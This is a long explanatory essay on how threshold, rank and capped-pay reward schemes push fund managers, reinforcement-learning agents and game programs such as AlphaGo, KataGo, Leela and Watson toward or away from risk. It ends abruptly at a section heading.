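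The measure is less strict about rare large losses than its name suggests. Maillard calculated that, with ρ = 3 and a monthly volatility of 6 percent, one extra unit of negative skewness (lopsidedness toward losses) increases the deduction for risk by about 3 percent, or about 0.2 points of score a year. The penalty for skewness grows quickly at higher volatility or higher ρ. A client especially worried about crashes, such as a charity that must make payments every year, should set a separate limit on possible losses.

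No formula can penalize a loss that hasn't happened yet. If the manager in the first example had started a year later and reported only after a good year, the record would have contained no loss. Rácz describes an extreme case in which a manager sells one option that is unlikely to pay out and keeps everything else in the safe asset. If the option expires worthless, the fund has a gain with no variation, and its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

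### Copying a skilled manager's record

A mimic can repeat this trick for years. In Foster and Young's analysis, the manager takes a fair bet every year that turns 1 into 1.1 with probability 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, and otherwise loses everything. The bet's expected value is 1, so the manager adds nothing. But the fund has a 62 percent chance (1/1.1⁵) of surviving five years, and if it does, it has the same record as a manager who can beat the safe asset by 10 percent every year.

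A manager with $100 million can make this bet by selling options that pay a fixed sum if some event occurs, such as a sharp fall in the market. Suppose each dollar of possible payout sells for 9.1 cents. The manager sells options that could pay out $110 million, collects $10 million for them, and keeps the $110 million in Treasury bills to cover them. If the event doesn't occur, the fund gains 10 percent plus interest. If it does, the buyers take the $110 million.

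Foster and Young proved that the same method can copy any sequence of excess returns that are never negative. If the target growth factors are x₁ to x_T, the chance of completing the sequence is at least

1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

It can be higher, because sellers of this kind of insurance usually receive a little more than the true odds justify. Foster and Young also prove that, under any contract that never makes the manager pay money back, the mimic's expected fee, as a share of the fund's expected value, is at least as high as that of the skilled manager being copied. For a $100 million fund charging 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of gains, with a safe rate of 5 percent, they put the mimic's expected fees at more than $40 million over ten years.

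This mimic can't raise the expected value of a manipulation-proof score. In the 62 percent of cases where the fund survives five years, its score is 9.5 percent at any value of ρ. In the rest, one return is −100 percent, which makes the score minus infinity whenever ρ is above 1. But the score can't protect a client who looks only at funds that are still open, and no contract can deduct an infinite amount from a manager's pay. If pay can't fall below zero, the payoff is convex again, even when the measure is sound. According to the abstract of *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, some performance measures are invulnerable to manipulation, but managers without skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior investing.

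### Why the usual repairs fail

High-water marks don't stop the mimic, because the fund reaches a new high every year until it collapses.

Deferring the bonus for ten years lowers the chance of collecting it to 38.6 percent, but ten years of false gains also make it larger. In Foster and Young's example, the surviving fund has grown from $100 million to $352 million and pays a bonus of $43.3 million. They call this the expected bonus, but it is the bonus if the fund survives. Allowing for the chance of collapse, a manager with no skill can still expect a bonus of about $16.7 million, on top of the yearly management fees.

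A clawback, which recovers past bonuses after a bad result, has a similar weakness. It can take back at most what the manager has received, so a mimic ends up with nothing if the fund collapses and keeps everything if it survives.

Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund does not help in theory either. Fair bets leave the expected value of that stake unchanged, so a manager who uses them to mimic skill loses nothing on average, and managers can often cancel the exposure with private trades. Stakes may work better in practice, since Lee and colleagues found that managers who owned part of their fund shifted risk less.

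Penalties look more promising because they can push pay below zero. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund deposits D million dollars and forfeits it if the fund collapses. The contract runs for one year and pays $2 million for an excess return of 10 percent. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and earned 10 percent on it, so the contract is worthwhile only if

2 > 0.1 × D

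A mimic has a 10/11 chance of earning the $2 million and a 1/11 chance of losing the deposit, so the contract is worthwhile if

(10/11) × 2 > (1/11) × D

Both conditions reduce to D < 20, so a deposit large enough to keep the mimic out also keeps the skilled manager out. Foster and Young show that this holds for any contract length and any pattern of penalties.

The theorem assumes a risk-neutral mimic, and many real managers would hesitate to run a fund with a 9 percent chance of collapse every year. Foster and Young reply that a cautious manager could run several funds, each making an independent bet, which would keep total income close to its average. They add that the manager needn't be dishonest, since someone who sincerely believes they can beat the market but happens to be selling insurance against crashes gives investors the same result. The theorem doesn't show how many such managers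 exist, and criminal law and the reputational damage from a collapse probably deter some of them.

### Looking beyond the track record

Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers can't distinguish themselves through a record of returns, and have to do so by disclosing their strategies and the risks that investors face. A client should ask to see the fund's positions and ask what events would halve its value. A list of holdings on one date isn't enough, because a manager can reproduce an option's payoff by following a rule for trading the index itself, and the list would then show only shares and cash. To uncover the risk, the client needs the trading records or a calculation of what the fund's trading rules would do in a crash.

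*A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* (Foster and Young, 2012) gives clients who can see only returns a test that no strategy can game. If an unskilled manager's fund starts at 1, its expected value relative to the benchmark is at most 1, and it can never fall below zero. The chance that the fund ever reaches 20 times the benchmark is therefore at most 1 in 20, since otherwise its expected value would exceed 1. A client who wants no more than a 5 percent risk of being fooled should wait until the fund is worth 20 times the benchmark, which takes more than 31 years if it beats the benchmark by 10 percent a year. After five such years the fund is worth only 1.61 times the benchmark, and the chance that an unskilled manager would have done as well could be as high as 62 percent. The test takes too long for most hiring decisions.

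*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) proposes long-term contracts designed to stop managers from gambling. In its model, even skilled managers may give up good trades for ones that lose money on average, because taking hidden tail risk makes them look better for a while. The temptation is greatest for impatient managers and for those whose skill would earn them much more if they attracted more money. Under the proposed contracts, the payment date changes with the manager's cumulative performance, whereas ordinary deferral fixes it in advance. The paper's result doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because stopping managers from gambling is a more modest goal than screening out everyone without skill. The contracts require both sides to commit for a long time, which is hard when investors can withdraw their money every year.

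Regulators have relied mostly on simpler rules, aimed mainly at banks. Since 2014 the European Union has capped bankers' bonuses at the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that amount if shareholders approve. The United Kingdom abolished its cap in October 2023, and two years later it cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses to four years. US regulators proposed deferral rules for large financial firms in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither. A cap makes a huge gamble less attractive by limiting the payoff, but a mimic who reports small, steady gains may never reach the cap. Since late 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to recover executive bonuses they paid on the basis of misstated accounts. That rule would not apply to a fund manager who reported every gain accurately until the fund collapsed.

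## Writing a reinforcement learning reward without building in a taste for risk

A fund manager who gambles for a bonus may still fear dismissal or prosecution. Nothing comparable restrains a program trained by reinforcement learning unless the designer puts it into the reward. If the reward isn't proportional to the outcome the designer wants, the program learns to give up some of that outcome whenever doing so raises the average reward.

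Suppose a program can take a safe action that yields 10, or a risky one that yields 0 or 19 with equal chance. The risky action averages 9.5, so the designer wants the safe one. But the reward is 1 for a yield of 15 or more and 0 otherwise. The risky action therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, and the safe one always earns 0.

### How training finds the gamble

Policy gradient methods nudge a policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the expected reward. Let the program gamble with probability p, and let a single number θ control that probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that raising θ makes gambling more likely. After each episode, the simplest policy gradient method, called REINFORCE, changes θ by

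learning rate × reward × d ln(probability of the action taken)/dθ

The last factor is 1 − p if the program gambled and −p if it played safe. With θ starting at 0 and a learning rate of 1, three things can happen in the first episode:

1. The program plays safe. The reward is 0, so θ doesn't move.
2. The program gambles and loses. The reward is 0, so θ doesn't move.
3. The program gambles and wins. The reward is 1, so θ rises by 0.5 and p rises from 50 to 62 percent.

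A second win raises p to 71 percent, and p never falls. Averaged over the outcomes, an update adds 0.5 × p × (1 − p) to θ, and 27 updates of this average size bring p to 90 percent.

If the reward is the total itself, the average update is (9.5 − 10) × p × (1 − p), which has the same size but the opposite sign. The same number of updates, 27, brings p down to 10 percent.

Updates are small when p is close to 0 or 1. Under the threshold reward, a program that starts out gambling 1 percent of the time needs more than 200 average updates to reach 50 percent. Cautious behavior early in training therefore doesn't show that a reward is sound.

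### Bending each step's reward or the whole return

In most tasks, the agent receives reward over many steps, so a designer can apply a curve either to each step's reward or to the episode's return. The table shows the square root, a concave curve, applied to four plans for a four-step episode.

| Plan | Average total | Sum of the square roots of each step | Square root of the total, on average |
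|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at every step | 8 | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| 9 at the last step, nothing before | 9 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 4 at each step, a new coin flip each time | 8 | 4.00 | 2.68 |
| 0 or 4 at every step, one coin flip for all four | 8 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

A program trained on the sum of the square roots ranks the certain 9 last, even though that plan has no risk and the highest total, because the square root penalizes rewards that are uneven over time. It scores the two coin-flip plans the same, even though the single flip gives the total four times the variance, because the average of a sum depends only on the odds at each step. A program trained on the square root of the total ranks the certain 9 first and the single flip last, which is what a designer worried about a bad episode would want.

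The learning rule can also build in a taste for risk. Many programs learn by temporal-difference updates, which estimate the future reward from each situation and correct the estimate in proportion to each surprise. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) applies a utility function to the surprise, and a convex function makes the learner seek risk. In one version, which Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, the program multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ. Its estimate for the gamble of 0 or 19 then settles at 9.5 × (1 − κ). With κ = −0.1 that is 10.45, so the program gambles even though its reward is proportional to the outcome.

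### What a step-by-step reward can't express

A designer who wants caution about the total might look for a per-step reward that produces it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that the usual kind of reward can't do this. A scalar Markovian reward is a single number that depends only on the current state (the program's situation) and the action it takes. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns under two such rewards. If both put every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, then

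G₁ = b × G₂ + a

for some constants a and b, with b positive. A risk-averse utility of the return keeps the order of sequences and changes only the gaps between them. If a scalar Markovian reward could express that utility, the utility would have to be a straight line, and then it wouldn't be risk-averse. This rules out the standard exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities.

The square root is an example of this difficulty. If each step pays 4, the first payment raises the square root of the total by 2, the second by 0.83 and the third by 0.64. A Markovian reward is the same every time the program takes the same action in the same state, so it can't shrink as the total grows.

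The theorem requires the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, to be at least 0.5. Designers usually choose 0.9 or more, and Skalse and Abate aren't sure the condition is necessary. The theorem also covers every conceivable sequence, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. In an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines the total, so a reward can transform the total in any way. The 0-or-19 choice is a tree with one step, which is why the threshold reward was easy to write. Skalse and Abate point out that writing such a reward for a larger tree takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would encourage different behavior in other environments.

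The result also concerns the ranking of all policies. For any single policy that follows a fixed rule without randomness, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. But training rarely finds the exact best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

The way around the theorem is to add the running total to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this total the agent's stock, and credit the idea to Bäuerle and Ott's work of 2011. To train on f(return), the designer pays at each step

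f(new total) − f(old total)

The intermediate terms cancel over the episode, leaving f(final total) − f(starting total). For the 15-or-more reward, the program earns 1 when its total reaches 15 and loses it if the total drops below 15. In tasks that always end and use no discounting, this method works for almost any curve, but with discounting it works only for some. Ávila Pires and colleagues found that they had to vary the starting total during training so that their agent learned what to do at many totals.

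Exponential utility is the only utility, apart from a straight line, whose certainty equivalents add up across independent payoffs, as O'Donoghue (2018) notes in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*. The program can therefore ignore its running total when choosing, as Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017) also explain in *Particle Value Functions*. The theorem still applies, however, so the designer has to change the training method instead of the per-step reward.

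### Clipping, logarithms, bonuses and rivals

Designers often clip each step's reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with a 60 percent chance and −10 otherwise. Its average reward is −3.4, but after clipping the average is 0.2, so the program takes it. An action that gives 10 with a 40 percent chance and −1 otherwise averages 3.4, but after clipping it averages −0.2, so the program avoids it. Dividing every reward by the same positive constant also keeps the numbers small, without changing the best policy.

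A larger penalty doesn't help if the agent's possible loss is already capped at a smaller amount. The assistant in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' example can lose only the 10 points of goodwill it has left, so raising the penalty for its riskiest answer from 100 to 10,000 changes nothing. The designer has to reward a safe alternative instead. In this example, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9 points, up from 1. If that reward also applied when goodwill was plentiful, the assistant would always ask for more detail, because the moderate answer averages only 7. The extra reward therefore has to depend on the remaining goodwill. This approach also requires an action that can't lead to the bad outcome, and some tasks don't have one.

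**Logarithms.** A logarithm is concave, so it encourages caution. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, designers first add a small constant, and the amount of caution depends on its size. With a constant of 1, the gamble of 0 or 19 is worth the same as a certain 3.47, but with a constant of 0.001, it is worth the same as a certain 0.14.

If each step multiplies wealth by some factor, the logarithms of those factors add up to the logarithm of the overall growth, so rewarding the logarithm at each step is the same as rewarding the logarithm of the total growth. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance raises average wealth by 5 percent but lowers its average logarithm, so the program declines it.

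**Bonuses for reaching a goal.** Suppose the program's reward is its total, plus a bonus B if the total is 15 or more. The safe action earns 10 and the gamble earns 9.5 + B/2 on average, so any bonus above 1 makes the program gamble.

The penalty for failure also determines how much risk of disaster a policy should accept for a chance of success, and designers can check this before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does so by finding the chance of a crash at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked equally. Suppose a 10-kilometer trip earns 10 for arriving, 0 for not setting out and −90 for crashing. Driving beats parking as long as the chance of a crash is below 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent, which is one crash every 100 kilometers. To require a million kilometers between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of about a million. According to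 Ávila Pires and colleagues, even the most cautious public reward function in this research would have rated driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers in the US.

**Rewards for beating other agents.** Suppose ten copies of the program each choose between the two actions, and the copy with the highest total gets a reward of 1, split equally in a tie. If nine copies play safe, the tenth earns 0.1 on average by playing safe and 0.5 by gambling. If nine gamble, the tenth earns 0.1 on average by gambling, but by playing safe it wins only when all nine lose, which happens 1 time in 512. Gambling is better whatever the others do, so all ten learn to gamble and the average total falls to 9.5.

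### Baselines are safe, but ranks are not

Rewards compared with an average might seem to create the same contest, but they don't. Policy gradient methods often subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward so far, to make the updates less noisy. In the two-action example, this changes the average update by

−b × [p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p)] = 0

The same is true of any number of actions, because the probabilities π(a) of the actions always add up to 1:

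Σ π(a) × d ln π(a)/dθ = Σ dπ(a)/dθ = d(1)/dθ = 0

Subtracting b therefore leaves the average update unchanged at every value of θ, so the optimum doesn't move. The proof only requires that b not depend on the action the program has just taken. If b is the average reward over a batch of n episodes, it includes the reward of the episode being updated on, but this only multiplies the average update by (n − 1)/n.

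With the total as the reward and p at 50 percent, a safe episode moves θ by −5, a winning gamble moves it by +9.5, and a losing gamble doesn't move it. Subtracting the average reward of 9.75 changes these steps to −0.125, +4.625 and −4.875. The average step is −0.125 with or without the subtraction. Many designers also divide by the batch's standard deviation, which in a large batch only changes the size of the step.

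Replacing scores with ranks moves the optimum. If each episode's reward is the share of other episodes in the batch that it beats, counting ties as half, safe episodes and gambles both average exactly 0.5. The half-point difference between them therefore disappears, and p drifts at random.

If the gamble instead pays 15 with a 60 percent chance and 0 otherwise, it averages 9, less than the safe action's 10. But its average rank reward is 0.6 − 0.1p, compared with 0.5 − 0.1p for the safe action, so the program learns to gamble. Ranks can also make a program too cautious. A gamble that pays 100 with a 40 percent chance and 0 otherwise averages 40, but it pays less than the safe action 60 percent of the time, so the program learns to avoid it.

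### What trained agents do

Few experiments compare how much risk the same learner takes when trained on a proportional reward and on a threshold or rank reward, with everything else held fixed. Most of the evidence comes from small tasks, and much of it comes from changing the training objective rather than the reward.

Ávila Pires and colleagues come close to a direct test. They trained an agent to maximize only the part of its return above a chosen level, which is the payoff of a call option. On a small grid, the safest routes always returned about 3. The riskiest returned about 4.5 one time in eight and about 2.25 on average. With the level set at around 4 or higher, the agent started down the riskiest route and got the highest return about one time in eight. If the first gamble failed, the agent could no longer reach the level by any route and moved at random. When they set the level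 so that the agent should have been almost risk-neutral, it gambled less but still averaged 2.6, short of the best possible 2.99. They attribute this shortfall to errors in choosing the level.

In simulated soccer, *Situationally Aware Options* (2017) compares a standard agent with one that maximizes its chance of passing a performance threshold. When the threshold agent started a goal down, it couldn't pass the threshold by moving the ball around, so it learned to attack and score. When it started a goal up, it played conservatively and rarely lost the ball. An earlier version, *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016), produced similar attacking play from a goal down with 150 time steps left. These agents behaved like leading and trailing competitors in sport, but the starting score changed along with the incentive, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the threshold.

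The closest comparison between rewarding rank and rewarding points comes from Mahjong, in which players compete over several rounds for the best final rank. *Suphx* (2020) describes one program trained on its score in each round and another trained on the result of the whole game. In one example, the round-score program tried to win the round at a serious risk of losing first place overall, while the whole-game program played more cautiously because it was ahead. This single hand illustrates the incentive but doesn't establish how often it changes play.

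Other experiments set agents' risk preferences directly. In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (2023), nine agents with different risk settings played against one another. The more cautious agents won more in a simulated sumo contest, but no setting was consistently best in a simple volleyball game. A reward for winning can therefore favor caution in one game and not in another. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a plain policy gradient learner and one with an exponential objective mostly avoided a gamble over losses. A third learner, whose objective imitated how people weigh losses and small probabilities, usually took the gamble.

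A learner with a risk-neutral objective may still not behave neutrally. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports training five agents with different risk settings to choose between a certain payoff and a risky one. Their choices mostly shifted in the expected direction, but the nominally neutral agent was slightly risk-averse. According to *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025), a tennis program whose reward included −1 for losing learned to play defensively. It won often, so its caution may have been a good response to the reward, even if the tactics looked unrealistic.

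Exploration during training can also look like gambling. O'Donoghue's method makes an agent seek risk, but only the kind that comes from its own ignorance. Someone flipping an unfamiliar coin becomes surer of its bias with every flip, though each flip stays just as random. The agent's attraction to untried actions similarly fades as it learns. On a grid task used by Maddison and colleagues, risk-seeking agents eventually succeeded, while no risk-neutral run did, even with 64 trajectories at a time. Experimenters therefore need to count gambles after training, with exploration switched off.

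The 0-or-19 choice would make a good first experiment because it takes little compute. The experiment would train the same program separately on the total, on the 15-or-more reward, and on the total's rank within a large batch, starting p at 50 percent and repeating each run many times. The calculations above predict that the program will almost never gamble under the first reward, almost always gamble under the second, and show no consistent preference under the third.

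## Deciding between win probability and margin in game-playing programs

Most board games have a threshold reward, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, whatever the margin. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. White moves second and receives compensation called komi, usually 7.5 points. A program trained only on wins and losses learns to estimate its chance of winning, and gaining or losing points barely changes that estimate when one side is far ahead.

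Suppose a program that leads by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2d)), and consider a move that gives away 2 points.

| Position | Chance of winning | After giving away 2 points | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 behind | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| Level | 50.0% | 40.1% | 9.9 |
| 20 ahead | 98.2% | 97.3% | 0.9 |

A program that estimates these chances by playing random games may not detect the loss. With 1,000 random games for each of two moves, the comparison has a typical error of 2.2 percentage points in a level game, far less than the 9.9-percentage-point difference between the moves. At 20 points behind, the typical error is 0.5 percentage points, almost as large as the difference between the moves in that position.

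### AlphaGo's slack moves

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It maximized its chance of winning, so it would prefer a 99 percent chance of winning by 1.5 points to an 80 percent chance of winning by 20. In the second game, commentators thought its move 167 was a blunder, but AlphaGo won. Irpan, who wrote about the match after each game, suggested that such moves may be either mistakes or what he calls consolidation, in which the program gives up points to force a sequence of replies that leaves less room for an upset.

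Consolidation fits the evidence better, at least for moves late in games that AlphaGo won. So a narrow final score is a poor guide to how close a game was. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

### What went wrong in the fourth game

Lee won the fourth game after playing unexpectedly in the center at move 78. AlphaGo replied badly but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent. The estimate collapsed at move 87, and AlphaGo played a run of terrible moves until move 101.

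The threshold reward doesn't explain the bad reply, because a program rewarded by the point would have replied just as badly if it had misjudged the position in the same way. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that about one game in five contained what the team called a delusion, a misunderstanding of the position that lasted for tens of moves. He had predicted a 4–1 result for that reason. The forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover (2016), includes notes on a talk by Aja Huang of DeepMind, who suggested that the right answer lay too deep in the search or that the training games contained too few similar positions. According to the notes, a later version found the right reply, apparently just because it had trained more. The notes are second-hand, but they agree with Silver's account.

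The terrible moves are harder to explain. Many were threats that Lee could easily answer. AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and values a move by the average result of the ones that follow it. Kierulf argues in *Wishful Thinking* that this average includes continuations in which the opponent ignores the threat, so a useless threat can look promising. The next table assumes that 10 percent of the search goes to such continuations.

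| Position | Chance after a quiet move | After a threat, if answered | After a threat, if ignored | Search's estimate for the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 70% | 65% | 99% | 68.4% |
| Behind | 25% | 20% | 90% | 27.0% |

In both positions the threat actually lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, because a strong opponent will answer it. The program avoids the threat when ahead but plays it when behind, because an unlikely blunder by the opponent would gain much more when behind. If only 5 percent of the search went to continuations that ignore the threat, the threat's estimated win probability when behind would fall to 23.5 percent, and the program would play the quiet move. Kierulf recommends valuing a threat by the opponent's best reply instead of by the average.

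Irpan gives a related explanation, that AlphaGo evaluated its moves as if it were playing against itself and so gambled on mistakes that Lee would never make. He had seen something similar in his own tic-tac-toe program. When it faced two threats and could block only one, it blocked neither and started its own line, which would help only if the opponent failed to finish the game. Every move in that position loses against correct play, so a win-or-loss reward gives no reason to prefer one to another. Irpan stresses that these explanations are theories.

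AlphaGo's position at move 87 doesn't seem to have been lost in that way. The professional player An Younggil identified move 105 as the final losing move. DeepMind had also set AlphaGo to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20 percent, and it played on until move 180. If the game was still winnable, a program that estimated its chances accurately would have rejected moves that lowered them. The evidence therefore suggests that errors in search and evaluation caused the collapse. The reward made these errors more damaging because it didn't penalize AlphaGo for losing points on failed threats. AlphaGo fell behind early in the fifth game, but that game doesn't help settle the question because Silver recalls that the program predicted a win throughout.

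### Why averaging the score is worse

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) explain in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* why rewarding a program for its final margin, instead of for winning, weakens its play. The search averages values over many positions, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a very likely narrow one.

Suppose a quiet move wins by 0.5 points 95 percent of the time and loses by 9.5 otherwise, while an invasion of the opponent's territory wins by 60.5 points 30 percent of the time and loses by 20.5 otherwise. The quiet move averages 0 points and the invasion 3.8. A program that maximizes its average score will choose the invasion, even though this lowers its chance of winning from 95 to 30 percent.

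### Shifting the komi

Go programmers therefore looked for ways to keep the threshold but move it to where points matter again. The technique, called dynamic komi, changes the compensation inside the search while the real komi stays the same. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, describe two earlier versions:

- **Score-based.** The program estimates its expected margin and adds a fraction of it to the komi. A program playing Black that expects to win by 20 with a komi of 7.5 would search as if the komi were 27.5, if the fraction were 1. The game then looks level, and giving away 2 points costs 9.9 percentage points instead of 0.9. The fraction is high early in the game and low near the end.
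- **Value-based.** The program raises or lowers the komi one point at a time until its estimated chance of winning falls within a set range, such as 45 to 50 percent.

A program that maximizes its margin may take unnecessary risks when it is ahead and settle for a respectable loss when it is behind. When Kierulf's program, SmartGo, is behind, it shifts the komi so that it plays sensible moves while waiting for its opponent to make a mistake. It has to return to the real komi before the end so that it takes the risks needed to win, just as a trailing hockey team eventually replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker.

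AlphaGo couldn't easily use this technique because its value network, the part that estimates the chance of winning, was trained with only one komi. A network trained with one komi can fail at another even if the two are close. Wu and colleagues describe a game with a komi of 6.5 that DeepZenGo, a program trained with a komi of 7.5, lost to Mi Yuting.

Wu and colleagues trained a network that estimates the chance of winning at 41 komi values at once. Each training game is played to the end, so its final score determines the result at every komi. If Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, the game counts as a win for Black at every komi below 7 and a loss at every komi above it. They tested the network with their own version of dynamic komi against a baseline program in handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones.

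| Handicap | Wins with a fixed komi | Wins with dynamic komi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

Dynamic komi helped at every handicap, and the program's gain was largest, 11.2 percentage points, with three stones.

### SAI's average over many thresholds

Morandin and colleagues' program, SAI, estimates a whole curve. If the program received x bonus points, its chance of winning would be

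1/(1 + e^(−β(α + k + x)))

Here α is its expected lead on the board, k is the komi (positive for White and negative for Black), and β measures how settled the game is. Near the end of the game, a single point can move the curve from almost 0 to almost 1, so β is large.

One result at one komi can't pin down both α and β. SAI's training therefore looks for positions in finished games where one side was well ahead, and sometimes starts a new game from there with the komi adjusted to make it even. The program then plays as follows:

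1. At the position where the search begins, estimate the chance of winning, p.
2. Find the bonus that would change this chance to (1 − λ) × p + λ × ½, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
3. Value each position in the search by its average chance of winning over all bonuses between zero and that one.

With λ = 0, SAI maximizes its chance of winning. With λ = 1 and a lead of 20 points on the curve used earlier, it averages the win probability over thresholds from the real one to the one that would make the game level. The position's value is then 83.1 percent instead of 98.2 percent, and giving away 2 points lowers it by 5.3 percentage points. No position can have a value above 1, so a huge win can't dominate the average.

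The range of bonuses stays fixed throughout a search. If each position had its own range, a blunder that put the program behind would earn it a positive bonus, hiding part of the damage. Morandin and colleagues tested the method on a 7-by-7 board, where the game is far simpler than on a full-size board.

### KataGo's bounded score term

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, an open-source program that adds a limited reward for points to the reward for winning. For a final margin of x points on a board b points wide, its utility is

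sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the margin but stays between −c and c. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 afterward. The network predicts the average and standard deviation of the final score, and KataGo averages the second term over a bell curve with those values.

With c = 0.4 and x₀ = 0, the quiet move in the earlier example has an expected utility of 0.90 and the invasion has −0.45, so KataGo plays the quiet move. It still trades some safety for points, but on a full-sized board one extra point is worth at most about 0.67 percentage points of winning chance.

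At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score it currently expects. Without this recentering, the arctangent would be almost flat in a lopsided game. For a program 40 points ahead, an extra point would be worth less than a fifth as much as in an even game, and the program would go back to playing slack moves.

Recentering also removes an incentive to gamble. The arctangent curve is convex below its center and concave above it, so with the center fixed at zero, a losing program would gamble with its score. Suppose KataGo is certain to lose and can choose between losing by 40.5 points and an even chance of losing by 10.5 or 70.5. With x₀ = 0, the score term is −0.29 for the 40.5-point loss and −0.23 on average for the gamble, so KataGo gambles. With x₀ = −40.5, both options are worth 0, so the score term gives KataGo no reason to gamble.

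Wu's experiments removed parts of KataGo one at a time, but none removed the score term from the utility, so they don't show how much that term helps. One experiment did remove the network's training to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Without those predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. A designer can therefore get much of the benefit of detailed scores by training the program to predict them, without rewarding it for higher scores.

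KataGo also trains for uneven games. In 5 percent of its training games, Black got up to three free moves on a full-size board, and the komi was adjusted to compensate in 90 percent of those games. The network takes the komi as an input, so a user can set it. Later versions have separate settings for a static and a dynamic score term, which a user lists in the forum thread *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* (2022). Another setting, playout doubling advantage, indicates to the network that one side can search more deeply than the other, which is useful in handicap games against weaker players.

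### Draws and weaker opponents in chess

Chess games can end in a draw, so an engine also needs a value for that result. A draw normally scores half a point. Suppose a solid opening leads to a win 10 percent of the time, a draw 85 percent and a loss 5 percent, while the figures for a sharp opening are 40, 25 and 35 percent. Both average 0.525 points, but a player who needs a win should choose the sharp opening.

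An engine can reflect this by changing what a draw is worth. If a draw scores 0.4, the solid opening averages 0.44 and the sharp one 0.50. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a draw setting that applies from White's side. A value of 0.0 gives ordinary scoring, and −1.0 gives Armageddon scoring, in which a draw counts as a loss for White.

Leela has a separate setting, called contempt, that describes the opponent. The user enters the difference between the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that this works because the engine has predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately since 2019. Against a weaker opponent, the sharp opening might win 60 percent of the time, draw 20 and lose 20, for an average score of 0.70, while the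 solid one wins 20 percent, draws 78 and loses 2, for 0.59. The sharp opening is now better even when a draw counts as half a point. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, Sadler gives an example in which Leela suggests sharper moves for playing White against someone rated 400 points lower.

Contempt addresses the problem Irpan identified in AlphaGo, which could not represent an opponent different from itself. But an inaccurate contempt setting can do harm, because an engine that assumes a weak opponent will take risks that a strong one can punish.

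### Watson's wagers

In 2011 the IBM program Watson played a two-game match on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. The prizes were $1 million for first place, $300,000 for second and $200,000 for third, so maximizing the chance of winning was the right goal. In the last round of each game, players choose how much of their score to bet on one question.

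Before the last question, Watson had a two-game total of $59,174. Jennings had $4,800 from the first game and $18,200 from the second, so he could reach at most $41,200 by doubling his second-game score. Watson bet $17,973, the largest amount that still guaranteed victory, because a wrong answer would have left it with $41,201. It answered correctly and finished with $77,147.

A trailing player may need to make a bet that loses money on average in order to win. Suppose you have $10,000 and your only rival has $16,000. The rival bets $4,001, which is enough to stay ahead if the rival is right and you double your score. The rival has a 50 percent chance of being right, and you have a 40 percent chance. If you bet nothing, you lose even when the rival is wrong and falls to $11,999. If you bet $2,000, your score falls by $400 on average, but you win whenever you are right and the rival is wrong,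 which happens 20 percent of the time if the two are independent.

This is the same logic as bold play at roulette, and it is sound for the same reason, since the size of a loss did not matter in the match.

### When an odd move is a fault

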